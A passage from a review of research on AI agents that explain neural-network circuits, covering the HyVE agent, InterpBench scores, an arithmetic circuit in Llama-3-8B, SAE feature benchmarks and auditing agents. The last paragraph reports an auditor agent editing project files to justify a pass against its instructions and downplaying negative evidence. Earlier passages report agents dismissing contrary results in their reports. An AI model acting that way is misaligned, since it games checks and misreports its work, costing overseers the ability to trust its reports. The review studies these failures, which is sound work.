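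To find out how much Claude relied on the evidence, they mixed noise into the tool results on IOI:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

Performance hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. This is good evidence that Claude used the experiments, since a model relying only on memory would do equally well with useless results.

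The flat stretch before it is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the right name, and the shuffled copy puts that 80% on a random word. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the random word gets at least 56% and the right name about 24%. On any single prompt, the wrong word seems to matter most. But over ten prompts, the random word changes while the right name still gets about 24%, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. Claude may have done this, or it may have filled the gaps from memory. Giving each head a false number would be a better test, because it would make a memorized list misleading without changing the evidence.

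### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They exchanged the query and key weights (KQ), which determine where a head attends, separately from the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it writes. The distance between two heads is

$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

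where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence and compares the model's predictions before and after the exchange.

They then calculated a silhouette score for each way of grouping the heads. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.33, and a head that is closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. The table shows the average score over all heads. Its last column shows how well the score agreed with the expert groupings, measured by rank correlation over repeated runs.

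| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups did at least as well as the average machine-made grouping on every circuit, and clearly better on three of the five. The best individual runs sometimes matched or beat the experts. On acronyms, both systems had a run that scored 0.30, compared with the experts' 0.16. A researcher could use the measure to pick the best of many runs without an answer key.

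Haklay and colleagues' measure, which they present as a proof of concept, still gives little evidence about whether an explanation is correct. The score depends only on which heads are grouped together, so a good group with a false description scores as well as one with a true description. The measure can also make unimportant heads look similar, because exchanging two heads that the model doesn't need changes nothing, whatever they compute. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, the content of the explanation determines the swaps.

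### Circuits that come with an explanation

Khan and colleagues used 84 InterpBench models to avoid doubtful labels and famous circuits. Each model's source program specifies what each part computes, and they excluded the benchmark's IOI models because an agent might remember the answer. They wrote a short description of each of the 163 parts in the remaining circuits and assigned it one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for a part that detects a property of one token, or "aggregator" for one that summarizes information from several positions. Most of the circuits are tiny. The average is about two parts, and the largest has ten.

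The HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain) agent receives the circuit and some examples of the model's inputs and outputs, then explains the circuit one part at a time.

1. **Observe.** It writes and runs code to examine the part's activations or attention, without changing anything.
2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes what the part computes. It hasn't seen the five tags yet, so they can't limit its ideas.
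3. **Validate.** It plans an intervention, predicts the result, runs the experiment and decides whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. Its instructions tell it to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.

When a hypothesis is refuted, the agent returns to the second step. It tries at most three hypotheses for each part, and if none survives, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. At the end, it assigns the tags and describes the task that the whole circuit performs.

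The model that computes the proportion of "x" tokens so far illustrates the loop. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the first MLP block gave similar outputs for all other letters but a very different output for "x". It hypothesized that the block detects "x", and tested this by replacing the block's output on an "x" with its output on another letter, and then doing the reverse. Each replacement had nearly the full effect the hypothesis predicted, and the explanation was correct.

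HyVE did less well on the attention head in the same model. It correctly explained that the head computes the proportion, but wrongly added that the head attends more to "x" tokens than to others. The head actually attends equally to every position and averages the block's marks. On the input a, x, b, x, equal attention gives the right answer of 1/2, while double weight on each "x" would give 4/6. The proposed test was to replace the head's output with an average and check whether the model's answer became less accurate. This would make the answer less accurate whichever explanation was right, so the test could confirm that the head matters but could not show that the claim about attention was false.

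### What the scores measure

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the descriptions, and each description received the lower of their two scores. The judges agreed well with human raters on a sample that both scored. The plan scores in the table come from human raters and cover only 17 parts.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
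|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of part descriptions (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| The same, without observation | 59% | 57% | 73% | 23% |
| The same, without validation | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of validation plans (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

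The tag scores look better than they are because the type of component limits the possible tags. In this benchmark, MLP blocks are always indicators, mappers or combiners, and attention heads are always aggregators or routers. Labelling every MLP block a mapper and every head an aggregator would get 64% right without any experiments. Qwen's 67% is only 3 points higher, and even Claude's 79% is only 15 points higher. The description scores are more informative, and the best is 0.59.

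The task scores also depend partly on examples of the model's behavior, not just on the circuit. HyVE is instructed to trust these examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found, so an agent can describe the task correctly even if it has misunderstood the circuit's parts.

Removing either observation or validation lowered the task score for every model, by 1 to 18 percentage points. Without validation, Gemini's score fell by 14 points but GPT-5.4's fell by only 3. Validation had a smaller effect on the descriptions, at most 0.07, so most of HyVE's score reflects the quality of its first guess. Khan and colleagues point out that even a correct guess needs a causal test before anyone should accept it. Without one, someone studying a new circuit can't tell a correct guess from a plausible mistake, because there is no known answer to compare it with.

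The agents' main weakness was testing their hypotheses. The hypotheses that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini formed about the 17 parts nearly always followed from the observations, averaging 1.94 out of 2 in ratings by one member of the research team. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments but often couldn't run them, because almost half of its code failed. Claude's code usually worked, but its plans were weaker. Many failures were simple errors, such as arrays of the wrong shape or token positions that were off by one, and better software could prevent some of them. Weak plans are harder to fix. Even the human raters agreed only moderately on which plans were sound, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

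Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, with the same language model and information but no prescribed workflow. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did (77%), but its tags and part descriptions were worse. It ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. An evaluator who looked only at the task descriptions would have missed the difference.

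### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

The same team tried HyVE on a circuit from an ordinary language model, which earlier research had located in Llama-3-8B. The circuit adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Khan and colleagues used their own interventions to determine reference roles for ten of its parts. They deliberately included four late parts that the model doesn't need, although their outputs seem related to the answer under the logit lens. The paper that identified the circuit came out after the training cut-offs that developers reported for the agents' models, which makes memorization less likely.

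| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small synthetic circuits, but here it often mistook suggestive signals for causes. The MLP block in layer 31 is easy to mistake for a cause because, under the logit lens, the right answer was among its top five tokens on 57% of prompts. But removing the block lowered the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

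Claude did its best work on a backup attention head. This head, in layer 16, attends mostly to the third number, so Claude hypothesized that the model relies on it to carry that number to the end of the prompt. Removing the head had no effect on accuracy, which refuted the hypothesis. Claude then proposed that the head takes over only when two others fail, and tested this by removing all three. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy fell from 100% to 75% without the main head for that number, to 41% without the first backup as well, and to 12% without all three.

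ACDC could easily have discarded this backup head. Claude found its role because the refutation led it to ask a better question. This is the strongest example in either study of an agent doing what an expert does, though it comes from a single circuit, and the same research team defined the reference roles.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Running HyVE on all 84 synthetic circuits cost about \$148 with Claude, \$77 with GPT-5.4 and \$34 with Gemini.

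### Newer models

Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these newer models on a related but narrower task. Each agent received a concept, such as the Portuguese language, and had to find the feature that best matched it among 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The agent could write texts and measure which features they activated. The benchmark then compared the agent's choice with one experts had selected.

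The best agent came close to the experts on selectivity, which measures how well a feature separates texts about the concept from other texts. Kimi K3 scored 92.9, compared with 98.9 for the experts. The agents fell further behind on steering, which measures how far the feature pushes the model's output toward the concept. The best agent, Grok 4.6, scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts. The agents were at a disadvantage on steering because they could measure activations but could not test a feature's effect before choosing it. Some of the experts' features also came from a public collection meant for steering.

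The agents' mistakes in handling evidence are more worrying. Claude Opus 5 sensibly tested a candidate feature for Portuguese on matching sentences in three languages. The feature was more active on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8), but Claude chose it anyway. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed that result as negligible in its report.

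The agents can design good tests, but they don't reliably accept the results. In one case where the checking went well, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that was active on sentences about cats and tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature responded to both, so Claude concluded that it detects the letters "cat" and rejected the feature.

Better tools alone may not fix this. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools have not clearly improved the performance of interpretability agents. Their examples include activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

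### Agents that test claims

In both circuit studies, the same language model proposes an explanation, designs the test and decides whether the explanation passes. People who do all three tend to judge their own ideas leniently, and separating the roles is one possible remedy. Automatic labeling of features has a similar problem. *DECODE* (2026) notes that language models often both write the labels and grade them, with no known answer to check against. It presents a tool to help researchers find doubtful labels by comparing several explanations and several measures of quality.

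In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) split the work among four agents. One proposes hypotheses, another runs experiments, and a third checks the data and retests the conclusion with other methods, datasets or models. The fourth decides what to revise, with an outside review by GPT-5.4. Each agent sees only the files the others leave for it, not their conversations. In the paper's case studies, however, all four ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so they could miss the same errors.

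To test how well it checks other people's claims, the system was given the main claims of 16 interpretability papers without the papers or their code. Human experts rated its experimental design at 83% and its analysis of results at 87%. It beat Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, by roughly 9 to 13 points on each of the four aspects the experts rated. These scores measure how carefully the system worked. Measuring how often it would reject a false explanation would require giving it some false claims.

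In Pythia-1B, the system found a head whose removal cut the model's accuracy at reporting another person's false belief from 86% to 34%. Removing random heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the head matters, but the system called it a "belief head", which is a claim about what it computes. The prompt states the false belief outright, so removing a head that only copies an answer from the prompt might cause the same drop.

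Other agents audit finished research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built one that reads a project's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and checks whether the findings extend to new data or models. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 published by people. Ten of the agents' projects were replications of known results.

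The auditor's verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, along with 51 that they had missed. The comparison somewhat favored the auditor, because the auditor ran three times and a failure in any run counted, while only one expert reviewed each project. The experts rated its reasoning above 4.7 out of 5. They took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the auditor typically needed less than half an hour for the agents' projects and about an hour for people's projects. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45%.

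Some of the problems were serious. One AI agent replicated the IOI study and reported that its results strongly supported the published hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The agent may have been repeating a conclusion it remembered from training. In another project, ablating the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as a random ablation. The human projects had faults too, including missing code for published experiments and a notebook that wouldn't open.

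An audit of this kind can reveal that a number doesn't match the code or that a conclusion contradicts its own evidence, but it is less likely to turn up a rival explanation that nobody has tested. The experts alone found 20 problems, many of which required judgment about scope or interpretation. In one, an agent had reported a neuron's effect as if it applied to a whole multilingual task, although the effect was measured only on translation.

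In early runs, the auditor sometimes edited a project's files to justify a passing grade, even though its instructions forbade this, and sometimes played down negative evidence. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to the files and tracking every change.
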